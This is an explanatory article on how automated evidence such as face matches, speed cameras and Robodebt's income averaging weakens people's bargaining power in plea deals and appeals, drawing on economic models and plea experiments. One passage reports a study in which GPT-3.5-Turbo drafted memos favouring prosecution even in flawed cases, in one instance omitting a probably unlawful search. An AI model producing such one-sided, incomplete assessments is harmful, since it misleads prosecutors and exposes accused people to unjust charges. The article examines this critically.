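# How automated evidence changes bargaining power when people contest AI decisions

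## How most accusations and automated decisions end without a hearing

Automated evidence is a match, score, flag, reading or balance that software or a device produces and that an authority or company uses against a person. Police look for suspects with facial recognition software, roadside cameras record speeds, and benefit agencies, insurers, online platforms and universities act on scores and flags. The person affected can usually dispute the result before a court, tribunal or complaints body, but most people plead guilty, pay, or let the appeal deadline pass, so nobody tests the evidence.

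Francisco Arteaga faced this choice in New Jersey. In November 2019 a gunman stole $8,950 from a store in the town of West New York. As the New Jersey Monitor reported in *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), state investigators ran camera images through facial recognition software, which compares a face with a database of photographs, and found no match. Local detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective made new stills and got back Arteaga's mugshot as a "possible match". Two store employees, one of whom was not there during the robbery, picked him out of a set of photographs. Arteaga said he had been visiting relatives in New York State, but his aunt's friend, who saw him there, died before confirming it.

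Arteaga's lawyer asked for the software's name, error rates and source code, and for any changes the analyst had made to the stills. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to such details, even though, as the privacy organisation EPIC (2023) noted, an out-of-state agency had run the search. Prosecutors answered that they could not supply them, largely because the match came from outside their jurisdiction. Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. Given the choice between staying there to keep fighting and pleading guilty to go home to his children, he pleaded guilty. It is still unknown whether the match was right, because the case never went to trial.

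Contesting an accusation or decision means disputing it formally, by trial, appeal or complaint. Conceding means giving up that dispute by pleading guilty, paying, accepting a penalty or missing the deadline. Arteaga contested, won the legal argument about access to the evidence, and then conceded.

### Guilty pleas

In a plea bargain, the defendant admits guilt and gives up the right to a trial. In return, the prosecutor drops or reduces charges, or supports a lighter sentence. A judge must approve the plea, but no jury weighs the evidence and no defence lawyer cross-examines the witnesses. How attractive the offer is depends on the sentence the defendant would risk at trial. Prosecutors offered Nijeer Parks, another New Jersey man arrested after a face match, six years in prison if he pleaded guilty and said they would otherwise seek 20, Biometric Update reported. He did not take the offer,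 and they later dropped the charges.

This way of settling cases is fairly modern. Before the twentieth century, English and American common law did not allow officials to obtain a guilty plea by threatening punishment or offering leniency, according to *Victims of Coercive Plea Bargaining* by Dervan, Edkins and Johnson. American plea rates rose sharply during Prohibition, when liquor cases flooded the courts. In 2012 the US Supreme Court said criminal justice was for the most part "a system of pleas, not a system of trials".

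Current federal figures support the court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 cases from fiscal year 2025, of which 65,099 (97.7%) ended in a guilty plea. The data cover only people who were sentenced, so the figure is a share of convictions and leaves out acquittals. Immigration cases, where 99.7% pleaded guilty, make up more than a third of the total, but without them the share is still 96.4%. Even in murder cases it is about three quarters. For state courts, which handle most American prosecutions, Dervan and colleagues give a figure of 94%, taken from a 2012 Supreme Court opinion.

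The US government told the Supreme Court that about a quarter of federal guilty pleas involve no plea agreement. Dervan and colleagues treat the other three quarters as pleas that prosecutors induced by threats of further punishment, offers of leniency or both.

England and Wales publish guilty pleas as a share of people accused rather than of convictions. The Sentencing Academy's *Guilty Pleas*, a fact sheet drawing on official data, reports that 74% of people accused of a serious offence in magistrates' courts pleaded guilty in 2024, a peak after a low of 44% in the pandemic year of 2020. The share of convictions resting on pleas in those courts must be at least as high, since it excludes acquittals and abandoned cases, but the fact sheet's percentage does not show how much higher. Defendants there receive a reduced sentence for pleading guilty, and the two sides may also agree on a lesser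 charge.

Some people who plead guilty are innocent. Dervan and colleagues recount the case of David Vasquez, whom police in Virginia accused of a rape and murder in 1984. Semen from the scene did not match his blood type, and prosecutors, who knew their case was weak, offered not to seek the death penalty if he pleaded guilty. He did, and received twenty years. Three years later, a similar murder in the same neighbourhood led detectives to another man, whom DNA tied to the 1987 killings, and the governor pardoned Vasquez in 1989. Many innocent people also pleaded guilty when Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that appeared in its Horizon accounting software, according to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab at the University of Exeter.

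### Decisions that become final by default

Many criminal cases never reach plea negotiations. Police in England and Wales can close a case with a caution, a formal warning available only to people who admit guilt. The Evidence-Based Justice Lab argues that this condition can pressure innocent people as well as guilty ones to admit guilt. Cautions are one type of out-of-court resolution. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics quarterly* (2026) reports 226,300 such resolutions in 2025, 7% more than the year before.

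Minor offences that do reach court often go through the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate decides the case from written documents, without a courtroom hearing. The accused person receives a written charge and has 21 days to reply. If they don't reply, the magistrate can convict them on the prosecution's documents alone. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025) reports that Single Justice Procedure cases made up half of the 373,084 cases open in magistrates' courts at the end of September 2025.

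A decision by an agency or company stands unless the person contests it before a deadline. A British benefit claimant usually has one month to ask the department to reconsider. An American patient whose health plan refuses to pay generally has 180 days to file an internal appeal. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users of large platforms have at least six months to complain about a removed post or suspended account.

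Unlike a guilty plea, which a defendant usually enters with a lawyer's advice and in front of a judge, a missed deadline may not be a choice at all. The person may have thought the case hopeless, agreed with the decision, or never opened the letter. The file looks the same in each case, so a low number of appeals does not by itself show that the decisions were correct.

### A lead, a proof or a decision

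How a person can contest automated evidence depends on how it is used in the case. The system's output may be a lead that starts an investigation, proof of the accusation, or the decision itself.

Police forces and software vendors usually describe a face match as a lead. An FBI official told Congress in 2017 that it "remains an investigative lead only", to be followed by human review. But according to CNN (2021), a prosecutor and a judge approved a warrant for Parks's arrest with seemingly nothing except a face match to connect him to the crime. In January 2019, a shoplifting suspect at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, handed officers a fake driving licence and fled by car, nearly hitting one of them. A search with the licence photo returned a "high profile comparison" to a picture of Parks. He had been 30 miles away, sending money to his fiancée from a Western Union office, and had a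 photo of the receipt, but it took nearly a year for the charges to be dropped.

Police can turn a facial recognition lead into evidence with very little further checking. According to court filings cited by CNN, a New York officer texted a witness one photo from a face search, asked "Is this the guy...?" and made the arrest when the witness said yes. The witness's answer then counts as an identification, although the software chose the face. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to review its facial recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and alert a prosecutor to any arrest made without independent evidence. People charged on a face scan and a lineup "often face significant pressure to plead guilty", Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Insurance Journal (2024). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes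 police in Florida still treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

A speed camera's reading, by contrast, is used as direct proof that a driver exceeded the limit. On some English motorways the limit varies with traffic, so the cameras must apply the limit shown on the overhead signs. In December 2025 the transport minister Lightwood told Parliament, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that some cameras had been out of sync with the signs. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a driver who speeds up to 50 miles per hour when the signs change from 40 to 50, and is recorded as speeding because the camera is still applying the old limit. National Highways, the company that runs these roads, found about 2,650 such errors since 2021.

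The fault came to light after somebody challenged a speeding offence, but even then the correction was slow. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes an independent review which found that National Highways first learned of a problem in January 2025 and, with others, missed ten chances to deal with it before the public announcement that December. Police forces then cancelled pending cases whether or not the fault had affected them, including more than 36,000 places on speed awareness courses, which drivers take to avoid prosecution. In November 2026 the government disclosed a possible further fault in the same cameras and withdrew their official approval. *C&AG* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that camera faults also invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences in Ireland, where two fixed cameras were affected.

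In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the software's output was itself the decision. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. The average could be badly wrong for anyone with irregular work. If the person did not produce records to correct it, the calculated difference became a debt to the state. The government later conceded that debts that relied on averaging alone had no lawful basis.

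These roles put the person in different positions. When a match is only a lead, the other evidence should be enough to support the case without it, and the defence can challenge that evidence. When a reading is the proof, the defence has to show that a particular device may have been wrong on a particular day. When the output is the decision, no accuser has to come forward, so the person has to start the dispute and loses if they do nothing.

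### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a result that wrongly points to a person, such as a match with someone who was elsewhere or a fraud flag on an honest claim. How much a positive result proves depends on the rate of such errors and on the base rate, which is the share of the people checked who did the thing in question.

Suppose a program screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. That yields 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest, even though the program classifies most claims correctly. If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, only about 18% of the same program's flags would be false. A claimant who hears that the program is "95% accurate" on honest claims therefore learns very little about whether their own flag is correct,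 because that also depends on how common fraud is.

Searching a large database of faces is an extreme case of a low base rate. At most one person in the database committed the robbery, and the robber's photograph may not be there at all. If it isn't, every match is a false positive, however good the software. This is why independent evidence matters so much after a face search, and why a witness who has only looked at the software's choice adds less than it seems.

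Lightwood compared the 2,650 errors by English cameras with some 6 million activations, a rate of roughly one in 2,300. This is the share of activations that the fault made wrong, not a lawful driver's chance of triggering a camera, which depends on how many lawful drivers passed. The fault struck when a limit had just changed, so a driver flagged at that moment had far more reason to doubt the reading than this average suggests. To recognize this, the driver would have needed to know when the sign changed and which limit the camera was applying.

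### Conceding a case one would have won

Many people who concede are right to do so, because the evidence against them is correct and a contest would only leave them worse off. The troubling case is someone who gives up when the machine is wrong and they would have won, because they had no way to find that out. Does evidence that people cannot test make them concede cases they would have won?

Single cases cannot settle whether untestable evidence makes people less likely to fight. Arteaga explained his plea by citing his children and the years in jail, and he might have pleaded guilty even with a full report on the software. Parks could refute the match without knowing anything about the software, because he had a receipt. The comparison suggests that untestable evidence would do most harm to people who have no independent proof of their innocence and can defend themselves only by showing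 that the machine erred. But such evidence could also make people fight harder, if they distrust a result that nobody will explain.

Conceded cases are also hard to study, since they end without a finding on whether the evidence was right. Research on guilty pleas has made the most progress on this problem. DNA exonerations have identified innocent people who pleaded guilty, and in laboratory experiments the researchers know from the start who is innocent. Much of the best evidence on why people concede therefore comes from criminal cases, and most of it from the United States, where prosecutors can offer large sentence reductions and many defendants wait in jail. Someone told to repay a benefit debt or a student flagged for cheating may have no lawyer, no offer to consider and much less at stake. They may face some of the same pressures, but that is an inference that needs checking against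 evidence from benefits, insurance, platforms and universities.

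## Bargaining power: what a person would face by contesting

In the standard explanation from economists and legal scholars, people decide whether to settle by comparing the offer with what they expect a court to do. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) applied this idea to divorce. Most couples divide their property and agree on custody without a contested hearing, but their idea of what a judge would order gives each of them "bargaining chips". In one example, a couple has to divide shares worth $10,000. A court would certainly split them equally, and going to court would cost each spouse $1,000. Each would be left with $4,000, so neither should accept less, and they will probably settle on $5,000 each. If the husband threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500, she has reason to doubt the threat, because suing would leave him with only $4,000.

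The wife is safe because she knows what the court would do and can afford to go there. In most disputes the odds are unknown, and Mnookin and Kornhauser note that the side better able to bear the expense or distress has an advantage.

Landes (1974) had already applied similar reasoning to criminal cases in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, first published in 1971. In his model, a prosecutor with a limited budget tries to get as many convictions as possible, giving more weight to those with long sentences. The defendant tries to do as well as possible given the risk of conviction. They make a deal if there is some sentence both prefer to a trial. The least the prosecutor will accept is the trial sentence multiplied by the chance of conviction, minus a discount for the resources a guilty plea saves.

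### When contesting is worth it

A simplified version of the defendant's side of this model fits any accusation or decision, in court or outside it. If conceding costs C, a person should contest when

C > p × L + W + T

Here p is the perceived chance of losing, as judged by the person contesting. L is the loss if the contest fails, such as the sentence after a trial. W is the waiting cost, which is what the person loses while the contest is pending, such as liberty, income or medical treatment. T is the testing cost, which is the money, time and expertise needed to find out whether the evidence is right. The person bears W and T even if they win. Bargaining power is how well the person would fare by contesting, compared with what the other side offers for conceding, so it falls when anything on the right-hand side rises.

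Suppose a prosecutor offers an innocent person 12 months in prison for a guilty plea, and a conviction at trial would mean 60 months. For this person, waiting for the trial is as bad as 2 months in prison, and testing the evidence is as bad as 1 month.

| Situation | p | p × L | W | T | Cost of contesting | Response to an offer of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine match | 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Refuse |
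| A match the person cannot rebut | 0.25 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 | Accept |
| No match, but a longer wait | 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | Accept |

With no match, the person would face less by contesting than by taking the offer, so they go to trial. A match that raises p to 0.25 doubles what they would face by contesting. The tipping point is a p of 0.15, so a match can change the decision by moving the odds of conviction from one in ten to a little over one in seven, even though conviction is still unlikely. In the last row, the evidence is as weak as at the start, but the longer wait is enough to produce a guilty plea.

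These figures leave out credit for time served. Where a court counts jail before trial towards the sentence, a convicted defendant loses nothing extra by waiting, and only people who are acquitted bear the full loss, as Landes pointed out. If the whole wait in the last row were credited jail time, the loss from contesting would be 12.4 instead of 13, still more than the offer.

The figures are also averages. In the first row, the person has a 90% chance of losing 3 months and a 10% chance of losing 63. Someone with young children might accept 12 months to rule out 63, even though contesting would mean losing fewer months on average. Landes expected most defendants to be risk-averse in this way.

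The formula implies that a person facing a small penalty should concede even when they are certain to win, if C is less than W and T together. Landes used this to explain why many people plead guilty to traffic violations instead of spending hours in traffic court. A driver who would lose £80 in wages and pay £40 for the camera's records to contest a £100 penalty would end up £20 worse off by winning than by paying the penalty.

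In the prison example, the person who contests and loses gets 48 months more than the person who pleads guilty. This difference between L and C is the trial penalty. Many disputes outside the criminal courts have no such penalty. Someone who loses an appeal over a benefit debt, for example, may owe the same sum as someone who never appealed. L then equals C, and contesting is worthwhile only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of waiting and testing, or (1 − p) × C > W + T. With a debt of £600 and an even chance of winning, the expected saving is £300. If finding old payslips, getting advice and taking time off work would cost £350, paying the debt is the better choice. An appeal can therefore not be worth making even when the agency threatens no harsher penalty.

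### Innocence, a hearing and fair treatment

An innocent person can have little bargaining power. Innocence affects the formula only if it lowers p, for example because the person has an alibi that a court will believe. A guilty person who is out on bail, has a good lawyer and faces a weak case may have much more bargaining power.

A hearing does not guarantee bargaining power either. Arteaga won his appeal over access to the details of his face match, but the ruling did not release him or get him the details, so waiting was still as hard on him and the match was still as hard to test. A benefit claimant may have a long and courteous interview with an official who has no authority to change the software's figure.

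Fair treatment is also different from bargaining power. A judge may apply the same bail rules to everyone without prejudice, but a defendant who cannot raise the money will still have a higher waiting cost than one who can. An insurer may treat a customer rudely but pay the claim in full because the customer can afford to sue. An explanation of a decision may make it feel fairer, but it improves the person's bargaining power only if they can use it to lower p or T.

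### Why innocence usually helps

Landes's equations do not include whether the defendant committed the crime. Landes thought innocence could still matter, because the evidence against an innocent person is likely to be weaker and because an innocent person may be unwilling to lie by pleading guilty.

Innocent people also know things that their accuser does not, such as where they were that evening and who saw them. This can make them more confident of an acquittal than the prosecutor expects, and in Landes's model, disagreement about the chance of conviction is one of the main reasons cases go to trial. In the example, the prosecutor might offer 12 months because they put the chance of conviction at 25%, which gives an expected sentence of 15 months, and take off 3 months to avoid a trial. A defendant with a good alibi who puts the chance at 10% refuses the offer, but would accept it if they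 also put the chance at 25%.

But what the person knows lowers p only if they can turn it into evidence a court will accept. Parks had a receipt to refute his face match. Someone who was at home alone can be just as sure that a match is wrong, but cannot show why the software picked them. They may be certain they are innocent and still believe they have a 25% chance of being convicted. Their estimate is then the same as the prosecutor's, so being innocent no longer gives them an advantage in bargaining.

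Innocent people can be at a greater disadvantage than guilty ones. A robber can guess what evidence the police have because he knows whether he walked past a camera or touched the counter, while an innocent person depends on what the prosecution discloses. Bibas (2004), in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial*, argued that limits on disclosure therefore make innocent defendants easier to bluff.

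In Landes's model, a defendant can reduce p, the chance of conviction, by spending on lawyers, witnesses and investigation, and a rational defendant keeps spending as long as each extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. Suppose that in the second row of the table an expert could show that the match is worthless, raising the testing cost from 1 to 4 but lowering p to 0.05. Contesting would then cost 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and the person would again refuse the offer. If the vendor will not let anyone examine the software, the defendant cannot buy that reduction. Detention also makes it harder to consult lawyers and look for witnesses, so a long wait in custody can raise p and T as well as W.

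A weak case does not always lead to a trial, because the prosecutor can improve the offer. If the prosecutor in the example learned of the alibi and offered 8 months, the innocent person would do better to accept, because contesting is on average as bad as 9 months. *The Innocence Effect* (Gazal-Ayal and Tor, 2012) found that both critics and defenders of plea bargaining generally assume that this happens, and that innocent people therefore plead guilty about as readily as guilty ones, for lighter sentences. Defenders see the lighter sentence as insurance against a wrongful conviction at trial. Critics answer that when prosecutors secure pleas in their weakest cases by offering lighter sentences, the process no longer serves to find out who is guilty.

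### Accusations become cheaper

The accuser also has costs. In Landes's model, the prosecutor offers lighter sentences for guilty pleas because trials use up a limited budget, and drops cases that have little chance of success. When software makes accusations cheaper to produce, more weak cases become worth pursuing.

A hypothetical agency demands £1,000 from each person it accuses of being overpaid and drops every contested case. If an investigator prepares each case at a cost of £300, the agency breaks even when 30% of people pay. If software prepares each case for £3, it breaks even when 0.3% pay. An agency that cared only about money and faced no penalty for false accusations could then profit even if nearly all its demands were wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme cut its costs in a similar way, by leaving recipients to correct its income averages.

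In criminal cases, software may reduce the work of bringing charges without reducing the work of holding trials. A prosecutor's office that can file more charges but hold no more trials has to rely more on guilty pleas. If software did reduce the work of trials, Landes's model implies that plea offers would get worse for defendants, because part of the discount for pleading guilty reflects the resources the prosecutor saves by avoiding a trial.

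Companies already sell AI tools for drafting charges. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) cites one called ProsecutionAI, whose makers promise to "turn 1 day" of work "into 1 hour". American prosecutors have reason to be interested, since many handle several hundred open felony cases at once and their offices' staff grew by only about 5% between 2005 and 2020.

Pulvino and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones had long since surpassed, write memos on whether to prosecute, based on 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspect's name and race, used short and detailed prompts, and made requests on behalf of either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They also wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to a problem that undermined the whole case. They submitted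 each request 30 times, producing more than 144,000 responses.

Each memo came with a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 favoured filing charges. The average was above 50 in almost every condition unless the report contained a severe flaw. The case of a person accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods averaged 70.9. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 points when the prompt was detailed and came from the defence, while a severe flaw lowered it by 35. Of the memos that mentioned a legal problem, 36% still recommended prosecution. In one report, police stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched them and found crack cocaine. The memo recommended prosecution because of the "seriousness of the offense" and did not mention that the search was probably unlawful. The suspect's race made no significant difference to the scores.

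Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model was biased towards prosecution, but some of their results have other explanations. The defence prompts asked what a prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there may be an accurate forecast. The minor flaws were not supposed to defeat a case, so a small deduction for them is reasonable. No human prosecutors assessed the same reports, which makes it hard to know how far the memos depart from normal practice. The results for severe flaws are more worrying, because when a prosecutor used a short prompt, the score stayed near the threshold for filing charges even though the case was no longer viable.

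The experiment did not test whether prosecutors would follow the memos, and newer models may behave differently. But if busy prosecutors relied on drafts like these, some people would receive plea offers in cases that a careful reader would have dropped. The legal flaw would help them only if they or their lawyer noticed it before they accepted the offer.

### How well the model fits

Bibas called the shadow-of-trial model "far too simplistic". Its supporters had used it to defend plea bargaining. They argued that the protections of a trial carry over into the deal, because a prosecutor has to offer a lower sentence if a court would throw out a piece of evidence. Bibas replied that many other things shape the deal. Defence lawyers' caseloads and pay can lead them to push clients towards a plea. Mandatory sentences come in large blocks, so the two sides cannot adjust them to small changes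 in the odds of conviction. Defendants may be overconfident, or fix on the first number they hear. In minor cases, jail time before trial can be longer than the likely sentence, so the bail decision matters more than the prospect of a trial.

The formula accounts for the point about bail because it includes waiting as a separate burden. It leaves out the lawyer's self-interest, and it assumes that people can combine probabilities and losses sensibly.

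*An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"* (Bushway, Redlich and Norris, 2014) tested the model on 1,585 prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. Each read a hypothetical case, with some of the information varied at random, and estimated the chance of conviction, the sentence after a trial and the best plea deal they would offer or accept. The prosecutors' and defence lawyers' answers fitted the model with minor modifications, but the judges' did not. This is good evidence that the lawyers who negotiate pleas think roughly as the model assumes, at least in hypothetical cases. However, no defendants took part, and p in the formula is the defendant's own estimate.

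Real cases fit the model less well. In an earlier study of case records from the 1970s, Bushway and Redlich found that the average plea sentence matched the average trial sentence multiplied by the chance of conviction, but individual plea sentences were often far from the predicted value. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because they had to use defendants who went to trial to estimate what would have happened there to those who pleaded guilty. Still, the model seems more reliable for predicting how a change in evidence or waiting time would shift overall plea rates than for predicting what one person will do.

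Defendants often depend on a lawyer to estimate their chances. Burke (2025), in *Understanding Factors That Influence Attorneys' Plea Recommendations*, reports four experiments with practising lawyers and people playing lawyers. As the model predicts, the chance of conviction and the likely sentence both affected whether participants recommended a plea. Whether the client was guilty also affected their recommendations, although in the simplest version of the model it should make no difference once the chance of conviction is fixed.

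Using interviews, exoneration records and experiments, Gazal-Ayal and Tor found that innocent people are significantly less likely than guilty people in a similar position to accept a plea offer. Some who refuse are convicted at trial and punished heavily, so innocent defendants receive harsher punishments on average than guilty ones who face similar evidence.

Helm's *Cognition and incentives in plea decisions* offers an explanation based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information both as exact details ("12 months") and as a rough meaning, or gist ("prison"). Adults tend to decide on the gist when it is enough to separate the options. For an innocent person, the obvious difference between pleading guilty and going to trial is that the plea means admitting to something they did not do, and a somewhat shorter prison sentence does not change that. A guilty person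 has less reason to care about the admission, and so pays more attention to the numbers.

Helm tested this with 3,375 participants, who imagined being guilty or innocent and decided how to plead. The discounts were based on those in England and Wales, where an early guilty plea normally cuts a sentence by a third and can turn a prison sentence into a community one. When conviction was fairly likely, a one-third cut in prison time persuaded only the "guilty" participants to plead guilty. An offer of probation instead of prison persuaded the "innocent" ones as well. The participants risked nothing, so the study is better evidence of how people compare offers than of how many innocent defendants plead guilty.

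If Helm is right, the worked example leaves out the effect of the kind of punishment. An innocent person who sees both 12 months and 60 months as "prison" may refuse the offer even after a machine match has raised the expected sentence from contesting to 18 months. The same person may give in quickly if pleading guilty means going home that day, as it did for Arteaga. Helm did not test release from jail before trial, but going home differs from staying in jail in the same way that probation differs from prison.

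In an earlier experiment that Helm describes, Tor, Gazal-Ayal and Garcia adjusted plea offers so that pleading guilty and going to trial always had the same expected value, whatever the chance of conviction. Under the simple model, the chance of conviction should have made no difference. It made very little difference to participants who imagined being guilty. Those who imagined being innocent mostly refused to plead guilty when conviction was unlikely, but became more willing as it became more likely. So an automated match that makes an innocent person think they will probably lose may make them less reluctant to admit something false, as well as changing the expected value of contesting.

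## The price of contesting: why innocent people plead guilty

In 1989 Chris Ochoa pleaded guilty to a rape and murder in Texas that he had not committed. He faced the death penalty if he went to trial and lost. Dervan and colleagues recount that he at first rejected his lawyer's advice to take the deal, and gave in only when his mother, ill from the stress of the case, asked him to accept it. He received a life sentence, and DNA evidence cleared him thirteen years later. Arteaga, by contrast, pleaded guilty after a face match because each further month of fighting would have meant another month in jail, even if he eventually won.

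### Trial penalty and waiting cost

Ochoa pleaded guilty because of the trial penalty (L − C in the previous section's formula), and Arteaga because of the waiting cost (W). The trial penalty only hurts people who lose, so good evidence of innocence protects against it. But everyone who contests has to wait, and even an innocent person with a perfect alibi waits until somebody looks at it.

Courts often describe a shorter sentence for a guilty plea as credit for remorse. A reward for remorse would depend on the person's attitude, so a judge could also give it to someone who apologised after losing at trial and withhold it from someone who pleaded guilty without regret. A trial penalty depends only on whether the person went to trial. The gap between plea and trial sentences can include both, but the whole gap works as a penalty for an innocent person, who has nothing to be sorry for and can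 get the lower sentence only by falsely admitting guilt.

Delay is also different from waiting cost. A year's delay may do little harm to someone who is out on bail and still working, and it can help a guilty defendant if witnesses forget what they saw. It becomes a waiting cost when the person loses something in the meantime that a guilty plea would save. In their study of the economic costs of American pretrial detention, Dobbie and Yang (2021) note that many of its harms can follow from even a short stay in jail that never leads to a conviction. Once a job is gone, though, it no longer counts towards W, because pleading guilty will not bring it back.

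Estimates of the trial penalty vary widely. Dervan and colleagues cite research that found sentences 57% longer after a trial in Pennsylvania and 64% longer in federal cases, so pleading guilty cut the sentence by a little under 40%. Adults who had pleaded guilty to felonies in New York City reported a much larger discount, about 80% off the sentence they had expected after a trial. Their expectations may have been wrong, but they acted on them. Court records are limited too, because they show the sentence a person received but usually not what the prosecutor offered, as the criminologist Shi Yan explained in ASU News' *ASU research finds greater likelihood of false guilty pleas during pandemic* (2021).

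### Accusing students of cheating

To learn how innocent people respond to a plea offer, researchers have to know who is innocent. The first studies asked people to imagine that they were guilty or innocent. In 1978, Gregory, Mowen and Linder had 143 male students imagine being accused of armed robbery, and 83% of the "guilty" students pleaded guilty, compared with 18% of the "innocent" ones. Heavier charges and sentences made the "guilty" students more willing to plead guilty but had little effect on the "innocent" ones. Dervan and Edkins (2013) doubted that people can predict what they would do if they were really accused, so they staged an accusation instead of asking people to imagine one.

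The participants were students at a small technical university in the southeastern United States who thought they had signed up for a study of problem solving. Each was paired with a second student secretly working for the researchers. The pair solved three logic problems together, and then each had to solve three more alone. In half the sessions, the second student asked for help with the individual problems, and all but two participants broke the rules by giving it. In the other half, the second student sat quietly.

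A research assistant, who did not know which students had cheated, then told each participant that the pair had given the same wrong answer to two questions. The assistant said the chance of this was less than 4% and the professor might treat it as academic dishonesty. The participant could admit to cheating and lose the course credit promised for taking part. Otherwise the case would go to a review board of ten to twelve staff, where the participant could present a defence but which, the assistant said, usually found 80% to 90% of students guilty. Participants found guilty would lose the credit, have their adviser informed and attend compulsory ethics training, which was nine hours of seminars for some and a semester-long course for others.

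| Training if the student lost before the board | Innocent students who took the deal | Guilty students who took the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hours of seminars | 11 of 21 (52%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| A semester-long course | 11 of 18 (61%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| All students | 22 of 39 (56%) | 33 of 37 (89%) |

More than half of the innocent students confessed to something they knew they had not done. There were only 39 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Guilty students were clearly more likely to take the deal, at about 1.6 times the rate of innocent students. Dervan and Edkins write that they were 6.39 times more likely, but that number compares odds rather than rates.

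The harsher training raised the share who took the deal by about nine percentage points in each group, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. For the innocent students, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 40. In a shorter report of the same experiment, *Pleading Innocents*, Edkins and Dervan suggest that the two penalties may have felt too similar because both came with an appearance before the board. In the debriefing, the students' two most common concerns were avoiding the board and avoiding a punishment that would take up their time later. If the students dreaded the hearing itself, they were trying to avoid something they would have had to go through even if they won.

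Two later experiments adapted the same set-up and varied the trial penalty. In both, guilty students were more likely to concede than innocent ones, and the size of the penalty again had no significant effect. The stated chance of losing affected only innocent students' decisions. A university cannot threaten students with anything like the difference between probation and ten years in prison, so the penalties may have been too small to change anyone's mind, and these results do not show that trial penalties are harmless. *Pandemic pushed defendants to plead guilty more often*, an article by plea researchers in The Conversation, reports that in studies with imagined prison sentences, a larger trial penalty leads more people to plead guilty, whether or not they are innocent.

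Advice had a far larger effect than the penalty. In an experiment by Henderson and Levett that Dervan and colleagues describe, 35% of innocent students conceded when they decided alone, and 47% did when an adviser only explained the options. When the adviser recommended fighting the accusation, 4% conceded, and when the adviser recommended the deal, 58% did. In interviews across nine American states, almost 45% of defence lawyers said they had advised a client they believed innocent to accept a favourable offer.

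The stakes in these experiments were low, and it is hard to say in which direction that pushes the results. A student may confess and lose a course credit to get out of the room, when a defendant would fight to avoid a criminal record. But the student also faced only a mild punishment for contesting and losing. Results varied between laboratories, which is a better reason not to apply any one percentage to real courts. The experiments are more reliable for comparisons, such as how readily guilty and innocent people accept the same offer, or how much an adviser's recommendation matters.

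### Waiting in a simulated jail

The cheating experiments had no equivalent of jail. Wilford and colleagues (2021) included one in a computer simulation. Each of the 704 participants created an avatar and watched it try on sunglasses in a shop. The avatar then either left them on the counter or walked out with them on its head. In both cases it went to jail to await trial. The participant could plead guilty in exchange for six months' probation, or go to trial and risk nine months in jail if convicted. Someone who pleaded guilty would be home in a day or two, while someone who refused would wait in jail for the trial.

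Half the participants also learned that the jail had a COVID-19 outbreak and that the pandemic would probably make the wait longer. According to ASU News, 44% of innocent participants pleaded guilty without this information and 56% with it. Guilty participants also became more likely to plead guilty, but innocent participants rated the outbreak as more important to their decision.

Every participant was in jail, so the study shows the effect of making detention longer and more dangerous, not the effect of detention compared with freedom. The offer, the trial sentence and the evidence against the avatar all stayed the same, so the extra 12 percentage points of false pleas came from the longer, more dangerous wait. Detention may also explain much of the 44%, although the offer also replaced possible jail with probation, which other research has found especially tempting to innocent people.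 *Pandemic Plea Bargaining* (Forston, 2022) used the same software with college students and varied the jail's precautions against the virus. The precautions made no significant difference, but telling students about COVID-19 made them more willing to plead guilty.

An earlier experiment by Edkins and Dervan compared detention with release. Participants read about people facing charges such as assault or breaking and entering and decided how the defendants should plead. Dervan and colleagues report that participants chose guilty pleas for innocent defendants three times as often when the defendant was in jail.

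No participant in these studies was actually jailed. Yan told ASU News that the exact number of false pleas would probably differ in real life, but the general pattern would hold. Lawyers' experience during the pandemic partly supports this. In a survey of 93 defence lawyers described by The Conversation, more than 30% had a client who claimed to be innocent but accepted a plea offer because of concerns about COVID-19. More than 60% also thought prosecutors were making more lenient offers than before the pandemic, so the burden of waiting for trial was not the only thing that had changed.

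### What detention does to real defendants

People who wait for trial in jail plead guilty more often than people who wait at home. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023), an American policy organisation, summarises St. Louis's meta-analysis of 57 US studies. Detention raised the odds of a guilty plea by 104% and of a conviction by 102%, and it lowered the odds of a dismissal by 39%. If half of released defendants plead guilty, a 104% increase in the odds means that about two thirds of detained defendants do.

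This comparison could mislead because judges do not detain people at random. All 57 studies controlled for the offence and the person's criminal record, but judges may also be more likely to detain someone when the evidence is strong, and defendants facing strong evidence would plead guilty more often even if they were released.

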